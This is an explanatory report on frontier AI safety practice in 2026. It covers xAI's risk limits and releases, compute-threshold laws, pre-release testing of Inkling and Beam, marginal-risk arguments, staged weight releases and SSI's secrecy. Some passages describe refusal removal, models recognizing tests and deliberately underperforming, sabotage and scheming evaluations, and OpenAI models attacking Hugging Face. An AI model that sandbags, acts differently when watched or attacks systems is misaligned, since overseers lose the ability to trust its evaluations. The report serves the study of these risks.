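Nobody outside xAI can check its risk limits or the reasons for them, and Grok 4.6's scores are high enough for that to matter. Without its safeguards, the model scored 67.4 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists tested by its creators averaged about 22 percent. Grok 4.6 also found the most important mistake in 79.6 percent of laboratory protocols when it had to answer in its own words. The human experts in METR's template scored 79 percent on a multiple-choice version. xAI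 may have good reasons for setting its limits above these scores, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than growing one.

The safeguards look stronger than before. Grok 4.6 recognized and refused every dangerous question in two internal sets on biological and chemical weapons, so it would probably have met the old limit of 1 in 20. Its dishonesty rate of 1.9 percent is harder to compare with the old limit because xAI now uses a revised version of MASK that doesn't count obvious role-playing as lying.

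### Whether xAI's limits control its releases

Critics have also argued that nothing ties xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, which is only partly true of the 2025 wording. xAI called the two limits its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment", and METR counted the company among the nine whose frameworks had conditions for halting a deployment. But the December 2025 version also allowed releases whose expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. Its example was giving a model with dangerous hacking skills to trusted defenders. That could be a good idea, but the exception wasn't limited to such cases, and xAI didn't say who could invoke it.

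The critics have better evidence from what xAI did. An earlier version of the framework, dated August 20, set the same limit on dishonesty (xAI, 2025). xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 26. The LessWrong critic reports that this model was dishonest in 71.9 percent of cases on MASK, above the limit of 50 percent, and xAI released it anyway. It was a specialized coding model, so its answers to MASK's questions may not have mattered much to users. If that was why xAI released it, the company could have written an exception for coding models into the framework.

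For another model, Grok 4 Fast, the result depended on whether it reasoned before answering. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its catalog of AI models, gives a dishonesty rate of 47 percent with reasoning, which passes, and 63 percent without it, which fails. A usable rule would specify that the worst result counts, or that each mode has to pass before users can choose it.

xAI has since strengthened the wording. The June 2026 framework calls evaluations "a precondition for release" and commits xAI to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. That answers the objection on paper, but xAI removed the numbers at the same time. With the old version, an outsider could compare 71.9 with 50 and conclude that xAI had exceeded its own limit. Under the new one, xAI bases the final decision on an overall judgment, and an outsider would find it very hard to show that a release broke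 the rules.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Laws now require frameworks from the largest developers, but most young companies fall below at least one of the legal thresholds. Legislators mainly base these thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because they can define it before anyone has tested the model.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Maximum penalty |
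|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, basic duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and reports of serious incidents | None specific to smaller developers |
| California's SB 53, full duties | The same developers, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Also a published framework that the company follows | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers, with the same two thresholds | A framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
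| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Models presumed to pose such risk above 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None |

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Grok's sexualized images were a serious failure, but they fall outside this definition.

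The duties begin before a model has finished training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that a frontier developer is one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the computing threshold. The revenue test for large developers includes the revenue of affiliated companies, so xAI qualifies through its owner, SpaceX.

A smaller frontier developer doesn't have to write a framework, but it must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the report's contents, including the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Only large developers must add their assessments of catastrophic risk. A smaller developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and it may not make materially false statements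 about catastrophic risk. Safe Superintelligence has no revenue and has not released a model, so it could train one above the threshold and still have almost nothing to publish.

The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let developers confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, instead of publishing them. A $1 million penalty is trivial for SpaceX, but a large developer must comply with its own framework, which makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one. This could help explain why xAI removed its numerical limits, though the company hasn't given a reason.

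New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main difference for a company is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is generally 15 days in California and will be 72 hours in New York.

Federal officials may still challenge these laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force that would contest state AI laws in court, and he called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so companies have to comply with these laws unless Congress or a court overrides them. A start-up that bases its safety plans on the hope of federal pre-emption takes a legal risk to avoid fairly light duties.

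The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's and applies regardless of revenue. A company whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The law's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that customizes someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

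Companies can demonstrate compliance with the EU's rules for general-purpose models by following its voluntary code of practice. According to the passages that METR quotes, signatories must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security, and its June framework uses terms from the code. xAI may have given regulators measurable tiers that it hasn't published. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the rules. A €15 million fine would be painful for a company with as little revenue as Thinking Machines.

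The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has no computing or revenue threshold. Reuters lists SpaceX, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI as having agreed to its year-end deadline, but not Thinking Machines, Reflection or SSI. Minimum standards for the signatories' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

### Where Inkling falls

Thinking Machines' first Inkling model shows how a company can estimate its own position. The standard approximation multiplies three numbers:

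training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces of text or other data on which it trains. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Inkling uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so the calculation includes only the active ones. It has 41 billion of these and trained on 45 trillion tokens:

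6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations

This is about 11 percent above the EU's threshold and about one-ninth of California's. Inkling would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but wouldn't count as a frontier model in California.

The margin in Europe is thin. With 40 trillion tokens instead of 45, the same formula would give slightly less than 10^25. But the estimate leaves out several things that would raise the total:

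- fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run;
- the work of relating distant parts of a long text to one another, which the formula ignores;
- any separate components that process images or sound;
- the computing power used to generate artificial training data.

The work omitted from the estimate makes it more likely that Inkling is above the European threshold. It is very unlikely to bring Inkling under California's law, since it would have to be about eight times as large as all the work the estimate includes. Thinking Machines has better records than any outsider and could settle whether Inkling exceeds the European threshold by publishing its own total.

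However, compute is only a rough guide to danger. Inkling crosses the EU's threshold although it scores far below the leading models on the Artificial Analysis index. Inkling 2 Small scores higher than Inkling, but if it took less compute to train, as its name suggests, it could escape the presumption of systemic risk. A company that waits for a legal threshold before writing a framework could therefore release a dangerous model without having to define what counts as dangerous.

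## Testing a first model before release

A young company about to release its first model has to find out how much harm the model could do, without an earlier launch to learn from. The work has seven steps, and a mistake at any of them can make a dangerous model look safe.

1. Choose the harms. The company writes down how the model could contribute to a disaster and finds a test for each route. It is tempting to pick only the dangers that already have a convenient public test. If a model accepts photographs, for example, testers should check whether it can diagnose a failed laboratory culture from a picture, which a text-only test would miss.
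2. Elicit the model's full ability. Testers give the model software tools, repeated attempts and plenty of time to reason. If they ask each question once at the default settings, they may measure much less than a patient user would get.
3. Test a helpful-only variant. Testers train away the refusals and repeat the dangerous tests. Clumsy training can also damage the model's knowledge, so they should confirm that the variant still does well on ordinary questions. Otherwise a low score might only reflect the damage.
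4. Bring in outside testers. They often have skills that the company lacks, and less reason to want a quick launch. But the company usually chooses them and decides how long they get with the model. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work despite doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.
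5. Compare with a baseline. A score of 60 percent on a virology test means little until the company knows how experts, novices and other models do. A company that wants a reassuring answer can compare its model with a very strong rival.
6. Decide. Someone compares the results with limits that the company set in advance. Without such limits, people who want to launch can call almost any result acceptable.
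7. Publish. The company reports its methods and results when it releases the model, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should test the version it releases, because a last round of training can change a model's behavior. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tracks this for larger developers, along with their elicitation methods and baselines.

### How Thinking Machines tested Inkling

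Thinking Machines Lab went through some version of every step for its first model, Inkling, which it released on July 15, 2026. Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and anyone can download its weights. After the launch, Thinking Machines described the testing in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company's own staff ran three tracks of tests.

- Weapons and cyberattacks. Testers checked what Inkling knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings.
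- General misuse. They asked directly for harmful content and also examined Inkling's behavior when it could use software tools.
- Harmful content in different media. They paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and sound. The pairs help to show whether a model reacts to the danger or only to an alarming word.

The company says Inkling's results on all three tracks were similar to those of other open-weight models. Four outside organizations also got early access.

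- Scale AI looked for ways to make Inkling break the company's written rules for its behavior.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable people, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested.

It made sense for FAR.AI and Apollo, which specialize in safety research, to get the areas where missing a danger would be worst. But Thinking Machines summarized all four sets of results in a single sentence, writing that the testers found neither abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond existing open-weight models nor, "where relevant", safeguards meaningfully weaker than those models have. A reader can't tell which organization reached which conclusion, how long each had, or what each tried.

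The fine-tuning study matters most for an open-weight model because refusals are easy to remove. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests, then ran these variants through its weapons and hacking tests. The variants gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

A determined attacker could do more than remove refusals, for instance by training the model on virology papers or working exploits. OpenAI tested for this before it released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that staff trained the larger model to comply and also to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. They concluded that this variant did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold and that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Thinking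 Machines credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of study but describes only variants that it trained to comply.

From all this, Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling's release probably wouldn't add materially to the danger from open models that people could already download.

### What Inkling's published scores measure

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives three safety scores for Inkling and eight rivals. Higher is better on each.

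| Model | Weights | FORTRESS adversarial | FORTRESS benign | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Open | 78.0% | 95.9% | 98.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open | 77.6% | 90.5% | 98.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 71.3% | 90.0% | 98.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 65.6% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 54.1% | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 36.0% | 98.5% | 98.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 96.0% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
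| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 82.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 65.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

In the adversarial half of FORTRESS, a benchmark from researchers at Scale AI, experts ask for help with weapons, terrorism and other crimes, often disguising the request as fiction or professional work. The benign half consists of harmless questions that look similar. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the adversarial half and terribly on the benign half, so the two scores should be read together. StrongREJECT contains a few hundred plainly forbidden requests and measures how much usable help a model gives, so it can detect a model that apologizes and then answers anyway.

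Inkling looks good here. It has the best adversarial score of the six open models in the table, 24 points above Kimi K2.5, and it rarely turns away harmless questions. Claude Fable 5 does 18 points better on the adversarial half but apparently fails to help with almost half of the harmless questions. If you simply average the two halves, Inkling gets 87 and only GPT-5.6 Sol does better, with 90. (An average treats refusing a chemistry student as being just as bad as helping a poisoner, so I wouldn't lean on it for the worst harms.)

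How good Inkling looks also depends on which models it is compared with. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), for the smaller model released on July 30, uses a different set of comparison models. It includes the open-weight MiniMax M2.7, which scored 86.3 percent on the adversarial half, well above Inkling. Inkling-Small scored 71.6 percent, but the safety section of its card repeats the one in Inkling's card almost word for word.

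StrongREJECT does little to distinguish the nine models, which all score between 98 and 99.8 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro ties with Inkling on StrongREJECT but scores less than half as much as Inkling on the adversarial half of FORTRESS. A company that published only StrongREJECT results could make the two models look equally safe.

Tests like these can also miss harmful text outside the final answer. Ubicloud, a cloud computing company, tested three of the open models in the table (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra). It found that in some cases the model refused in its visible answer but included the forbidden content in its written reasoning, which anyone who runs an open model can read.

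The larger problem is that all three scores depend on refusals, but for a downloaded model, what the helpful-only variant can do matters more. Thinking Machines published no numerical results for weapons, hacking or loss of control. On loss of control, it says it tested for strategic deception and the potential for sabotage and found Inkling "materially below frontier capabilities". Outsiders can't check that comparison or see how close Inkling came to a dangerous level.

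Some secrecy about weapons-related tests is reasonable because the questions themselves can be hazardous. A total score on an established test reveals much less. xAI published such a score for Grok 4.6 tested without its safeguards, so Thinking Machines could probably do the same.

Thinking Machines also hadn't published any conditions for stopping a release when it released Inkling. A bad enough test result might have delayed the launch, but nobody outside the company knows what result that would have taken.

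Thinking Machines acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies when a user presents a harmful request indirectly or as role-play. The company recommends adding a separate filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard. This is good advice for a business running a chatbot, but it won't stop a criminal who runs a private copy of the model without a filter.

### Beam 1.0

Reflection AI previewed its first model, Beam, on October 5, 2026, and published the weights 11 days later. According to Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff*, an advertisement for a safety job, the company has published an Open Safety Framework and a Beam Safety Technical Report. The job includes testing models for manipulation, loss of control, and help with biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. The results are supposed to inform launch decisions.

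A job advertisement is better evidence of what a company plans than of what it has finished. Still, several of the listed duties address problems specific to open weights. One is to check that safety training still works in compressed copies of a model, which need less hardware but can behave slightly differently. Another is to study resistance to "abliteration", a way of removing refusals by editing a model's internals. Reflection also wants trials that measure how much a model helps real people, including in a laboratory. These trials cost far more than a multiple-choice test but measure the danger much more directly.

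The advertisement is for someone willing to make "high-stakes decisions regarding model release and safety thresholds". This suggests that safety staff have some say over launches, but it doesn't show that they can stop one.

Reflection released Beam's weights along with tools for measuring how customization changes the model's safety guardrails, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. A hospital that trains Beam on its own records could use the tools to check whether it has accidentally weakened the model's refusals, but they don't stop a user from removing the refusals deliberately.

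In a mission statement quoted in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026), Reflection argues that open systems are safer because more researchers can find their flaws and improve their safeguards. Openness does let more researchers find flaws, but the company can fix them only in its next release, and copies already downloaded keep working. Openness therefore helps more to fix flaws that honest users want fixed than to remove abilities that attackers want to keep.

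Hacking is the first danger to examine in Beam. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection aims the model at coding and agent work and had it make more than 100 million practice attempts at tasks over four weeks. FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, 16 points behind the leader. That makes it look fairly harmless, but an overall score can hide a particular strength.

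The same training makes elicitation harder. Reflection penalized Beam for using unnecessary tokens, so Beam may stop reasoning sooner than an attacker would want. Testers should check whether extra training or different instructions make it reason for longer, and whether longer reasoning raises its scores on dangerous tasks.

Beam faced no government review before its release. According to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews in August 2026. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released, therefore get less official scrutiny than some models that a company could switch off.

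### Grok 4 and its successors

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. Eight days later, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that the company claimed to have evaluated the model internally but had given no details. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, six weeks after the release. It covers willingness to assist with abuse, worrying tendencies such as dishonesty, and knowledge useful for weapons or hacking.

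xAI published Grok 4's model card after the launch. The tests in a late card can still be good, but customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the card, and outsiders couldn't tell which tests xAI had run before the launch and which it had added after the criticism.

Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, ran its own tests. On its *Grok 4* page, the company warns that the model was "less aligned" than other models it had evaluated and offered in the same way, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft had a commercial reason to make the model look good, which makes the warning more believable.

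xAI documented later models more regularly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, reused the refusal test from Grok 4 and concluded that the new model presented "a low risk for malicious use and loss of control". xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, used the test again and described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons, among other things.

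Reusing a test is better than improvising each time because staff can compare versions. But this test consists of single requests, and a real user can approach a forbidden subject gradually over 20 messages. Scores can also rise because developers have trained the model on similar requests, even if the model remains easy to fool in other ways.

By April 2026, xAI was testing more. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as well as weapons and hacking risks. Grok 4.20 can run as several agents working together, so a thorough tester would run the tests for dangerous capabilities in that mode as well as with a single agent.

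The stated aim of the Grok 4.20 card was to assess the model's safety, but in the Grok 4.5 card, xAI writes that the primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities and show where it is most useful. With Grok 4.6 in August, xAI again reported results on weapons knowledge. A customer who relies on these cards can't assume that the next one will cover the same topics.

Thinking Machines did better than xAI on timing and outside testing, but xAI eventually disclosed more about its model's knowledge. Neither company has published everything a reader would need to judge a release.

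### When a model recognizes the test

Even complete results can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model would sabotage 2 percent of real tasks of a certain kind. In 1,000 realistic tests, it should sabotage about 20. But if it recognizes 99 percent of the tests and sabotages none of those, only ten tests still measure its ordinary behavior, and the company has about an 82 percent chance (0.98^10) of finding no sabotage in all 1,000.

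Running more tests of the same kind helps only a little, since the model recognizes most of those too. Testers can instead copy tasks from real use, look for remarks about testing in the model's reasoning, and compare how it behaves when it seems to suspect a test with how it behaves when it doesn't. Because a model might leave such suspicions out of its written reasoning, researchers with access to the weights can also try to suppress the internal signals that accompany them and see whether the model behaves worse.

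Reflection's partnership with Andon Labs takes another approach by having Beam run a real business. Because the customers and money are real, Beam has less reason to suspect that the situation is staged. But nobody can safely test whether a model would help with a biological attack this way.

A model that recognizes a test can also distort measurements of its ability by deliberately giving poor answers on dangerous subjects. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) has a section on such selective performance. Removing refusals may not solve this problem, because a model can appear to cooperate while giving wrong answers. Testers can train the model on correct answers to similar questions and see whether its score rises by more than the new information would explain.

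Apollo tested Inkling for awareness of being tested, but Thinking Machines didn't publish how often Inkling showed it. Knowing the rate would help readers decide how far to trust the results on scheming and sabotage.

### The case for judging marginal risk

Thinking Machines based its decision to release Inkling on marginal risk, and the argument is fairly strong. A criminal who can't get Inkling can use a comparable open model, so withholding it would protect almost nobody. It would also deprive honest users of a model they can run privately, and researchers of one whose internals they can study. Thinking Machines notes that only direct study of open weights let researchers learn how shallow refusals are.

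Inkling was also behind some of its open rivals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it solved 63.8 percent of tasks, while GLM-5.2 solved 82.7 percent. An attacker who wanted a hacking assistant would have had little reason to choose Inkling, unless it was much better at hacking than at other tasks.

The comparison depends on how carefully earlier models were released. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, published no safety framework for the model. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, any other company can cite it to justify releasing one just as dangerous.

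A model can add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable than existing models. In its compressed form, Inkling-Small runs on one Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs four. The two scored almost the same (40 and 41) on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that July. Comparing only their scores would suggest that Inkling-Small added no risk, even though more people could afford to run it. Reflection says Beam is three to four times as efficient as rival Western open models, which could give an attacker with a fixed budget several times as many attempts.

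Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's accessibility, ease of customization and ability to handle images and sound would make it easier to cause harm, but it didn't explain how it measured any of these.

### How small increases add up

The marginal-risk standard has a deeper problem when companies apply it repeatedly. Suppose novices using the best open model succeed at 12 percent of attempts at a dangerous laboratory task, and each company may release a model that raises this figure by no more than three percentage points.

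| Hypothetical release | Best open model beforehand | New model | Increase | Within the three-point limit? | Below a fixed limit of 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 14% | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| B | 14% | 17% | 3 points | Yes | Yes |
| C | 17% | 19% | 2 points | Yes | Yes |
| D | 19% | 22% | 3 points | Yes | No |
| E | 22% | 25% | 3 points | Yes | No |

The success rate more than doubles even though every company follows its rule. Each release becomes the baseline for the next, so each comparison leaves out the earlier increases. A fixed limit would have stopped release D.

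Risk can also build up when companies release models at about the same time. Suppose an attack has three steps, and a novice has an independent 30 percent chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is 2.7 percent. If three companies then each release a model that doubles the chance of success at a different step, a novice who uses all three models has a 21.6 percent chance of completing the attack.

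- With any one of the new models, the chance of completing the attack is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 5.4 percent. The increase is 2.7 points, so each company passes the three-point test.
- With all three, it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6 percent. The total increase is almost 19 points.

Companies sometimes release models almost simultaneously. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, a day before Reflection published those of Beam, so neither company had much chance to include the other's final model in its own assessment. According to Marshall, both models trailed the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench, so there is no particular reason to think that this pair was dangerous.

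A company can limit the problem by setting a fixed level of danger above which it won't publish a model's weights, however little the model adds to the danger from models already available. It compares the new model with those models only below that level. OpenAI's two questions about gpt-oss had roughly this structure.

A fixed limit is difficult to apply when existing open models have already passed it. Refusing to release another one then protects little, as defenders of the marginal standard argue. But the company should have to show that an existing model is as good at the specific dangerous task, and as cheap and easy to use. A similar score on a general index isn't enough. The company should also compare its model with those available at a fixed date, such as two years earlier, so that the total increase stays visible.

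### Releasing weights in stages

A company can reduce its reliance on predictions by widening access gradually. Thinking Machines describes several possible stages.

1. Defenders get early access through the company's own service, so that they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities.
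2. The public gets access through the same service while the company watches for misuse.
3. Users customize the model on the company's computers.
4. Selected safety researchers examine the model's internals.
5. The company publishes the weights.

These stages don't have to come in this order, and a model can stay at any of them indefinitely. Customization through a hosted service offers many of the benefits of open weights while letting the company correct mistakes. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a business reason to favor that stage, but the safety argument holds regardless.

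Inkling apparently didn't go through a long staged public release. Its model card gives one release date and lists both Tinker access and downloadable weights. The company was more careful with Inkling 2 Small in November, offering it only through Tinker at first. FutureSearch describes the 11 days between Beam's preview and open release as early access. That is enough time to find obvious faults but not to run a serious laboratory trial.

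Early access helps only if defenders can use the time. According to The Next Web, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, but a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A staged release therefore needs to give the slowest important defenders enough time. Two weeks' notice, for example, would do little for a hospital that takes six months to replace its software.

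Monitoring has a similar weakness. Someone planning a serious attack may know the company is watching and wait until it releases the weights. A month without incidents on a hosted service is therefore good evidence about ordinary misuse but weak evidence about the most dangerous users. Before releasing the weights, a company still has to test the model with the kinds of modifications an attacker could make.

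Thinking Machines is also interested in keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Much of a model's knowledge of biology comes from particular documents, so developers can remove some of them from the training data. In early experiments, this reduced performance on dangerous tasks and left unrelated abilities intact. Filtering could remain effective longer than training a model to refuse, because attackers can't unlock knowledge the model doesn't contain. But a capable model might infer some of the missing information, and an attacker could supply the missing papers. Testers should therefore give a filtered model those papers and measure how much of its dangerous ability returns.

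Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't settled what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, or what should pause the process. Until it does, each decision to publish weights will depend heavily on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

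## Judging a company that has released nothing

Outsiders can check some of what the companies behind Inkling and Grok say about safety, because anyone can download Inkling or question Grok, but Safe Superintelligence has released nothing they can check. In mid-November 2026, FutureSearch's *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) found no model, product, paper or public demonstration in the company's 29-month history, and put the chance that it would release or announce a model before the end of the year at 5 percent. No report of a release had appeared by early December.

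### The public record

Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded SSI in June 2024, with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024). When TIME asked for an interview that year, a spokesperson said Sutskever was in "Monk Mode". For a long time the company's website had little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for a job.

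SSI's funding is only slightly better documented than its research. SSI's *Updates* (2025) announced the first $1 billion in September 2024. Another $2 billion followed in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, the latest reported. In July 2026, NVIDIA (2026) described its investment only as "substantial", and the $5 billion figure in eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) comes from press reports. That $5 billion would be more than half of the total funding usually given for SSI.

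When Sutskever became chief executive in 2025, he told staff and investors that the technical team would continue to report to him. He therefore runs both the company and its research, and presumably decides when a system is safe enough to make more capable. SSI hasn't said whether anyone could overrule him.

The closest SSI came to a release was a rumor. In early August 2026, Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company would launch its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado of a16z, a venture capital firm that had also invested in SSI, wrote that he had just gained access to the year's most important model. He didn't name it, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). A commentator then passed on unverified talk of a breakthrough at a lab outside the leading group, and many people concluded that all three remarks were about SSI.

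No launch followed. People who had heard Baker's prediction were ready to read any vague post as a reference to SSI, so the clues were not the independent confirmation they had seemed to be.

### The case for the direct route

SSI's original plan was to build superintelligence without first selling weaker systems. The fullest public explanation is Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview in which Sutskever argues both for and against the plan. His main argument for it is that companies in the market join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while a company with nothing to sell can wait to release a system until it is ready.

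Sutskever also thinks that selling products leaves AI companies with less for research. They spend much of their computing budget on serving customers, and they need engineers and salespeople as well as researchers who work on product features. In his view, this makes their research budgets closer to SSI's than the headline sums suggest. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that such companies divide their computing power among many projects. Focusing on fewer projects probably helps a small lab, but not enough to make up for a gap that large.

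Another advantage of secrecy is that it slows the spread of dangerous methods. Sutskever expects that when one company releases a system that learns as well as a person, its rivals won't know how it works but will know that something different is possible, "and that is information". If the method is dangerous in careless hands, it helps for the company to stay silent longer. But companies also stay silent to protect trade secrets. When Patel asked how to make machines learn more like people, Sutskever said that circumstances made his ideas hard to discuss in detail, but he didn't say whether his concern was danger or competition.

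The most interesting argument is that SSI can design safety and capability together. Sutskever's version runs roughly as follows.

1. Today's models generalize much worse than people do. They excel at tasks like those in their training and then make strange mistakes on slightly different ones.
2. Learning what people value, and acting on it, are also things that a model might do well in training and badly elsewhere.
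3. A method that made generalization reliable could therefore make a system both more capable and better aligned.

Sutskever posed the second step as a question and said that nobody can yet say what much better generalization would do. The third step also has a gap, because a system that generalizes well should understand what people want in unfamiliar situations, but someone still has to make it care about what they want.

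Sutskever would like AI to care about sentient life, including any sentient AIs. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so this aim could leave humans with little control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He added that capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

RESI, a nonprofit institute that wants superintelligence to be safe by design, offers some support for working this way. It argues that testing can find failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". Its researchers want to define safety properties precisely and analyze a system's guarantees before anyone deploys it. SSI may be attempting something similar. But people should accept a guarantee only if they can inspect its definitions and assumptions, and SSI hasn't published any.

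### What the direct route gives up

Because SSI works in secret, its own staff have to find all its mistakes. When Sutskever's old team at OpenAI published its work on weak supervisors, it included the task on which the method did poorly, so researchers elsewhere could try to fix the problem. Fifty people who joined SSI because they believe in Sutskever's approach may struggle to notice if a basic assumption is wrong.

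The company also gets no practice with real users. Patel pointed out that airplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He couldn't think of an engineering field where the final product had become safer mainly because its designers thought about it. The comparison is limited because engineers can study a crashed airplane and improve the next one, but people might not get a second chance if a superintelligence escaped control. That risk strengthens the case for learning from weaker systems first, a stage SSI proposed to skip.

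An unreleased model can still do harm. According to *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face included one the company had not released. SSI could face the same danger if it lets its models write code or run experiments on its own computers. Outsiders don't know whether it does, and the laws described earlier require little disclosure from a company with no revenue and no released model.

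When a company with millions of customers has a failure, people outside the company usually see it. SSI has released nothing, so the only people who see a failure there might be employees whose shares would lose value if the news got out.

### Sutskever's change of mind

Patel published the Sutskever interview on November 25, 2025. Sutskever says in it that SSI has raised $3 billion, which fits that date because Nvidia's investment later raised the total. He was therefore reconsidering the plan eight months before the Nvidia deal. FutureSearch wrongly dates the interview to July 2026, the month of the deal, which would suggest that a new investor had softened his position.

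Asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever said "Maybe." He said the plan might change because superintelligence could take a long time and because it is valuable for the world to see the most powerful AI at work. He later forecast that a system able to learn as well as a person, and then surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away. On that forecast, a company that waited for such a system would release nothing until between late 2030 and 2045.

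Sutskever described two different kinds of gradual release. He said that even the direct route would involve a gradual release, and that the open question was "what is the first thing that you get out of the door". SSI could meet that description by building a superintelligence in secret and then giving it to 100 customers, then 10,000. This would limit the damage from an early mistake, but nobody outside the company would have had any experience with a weaker version.

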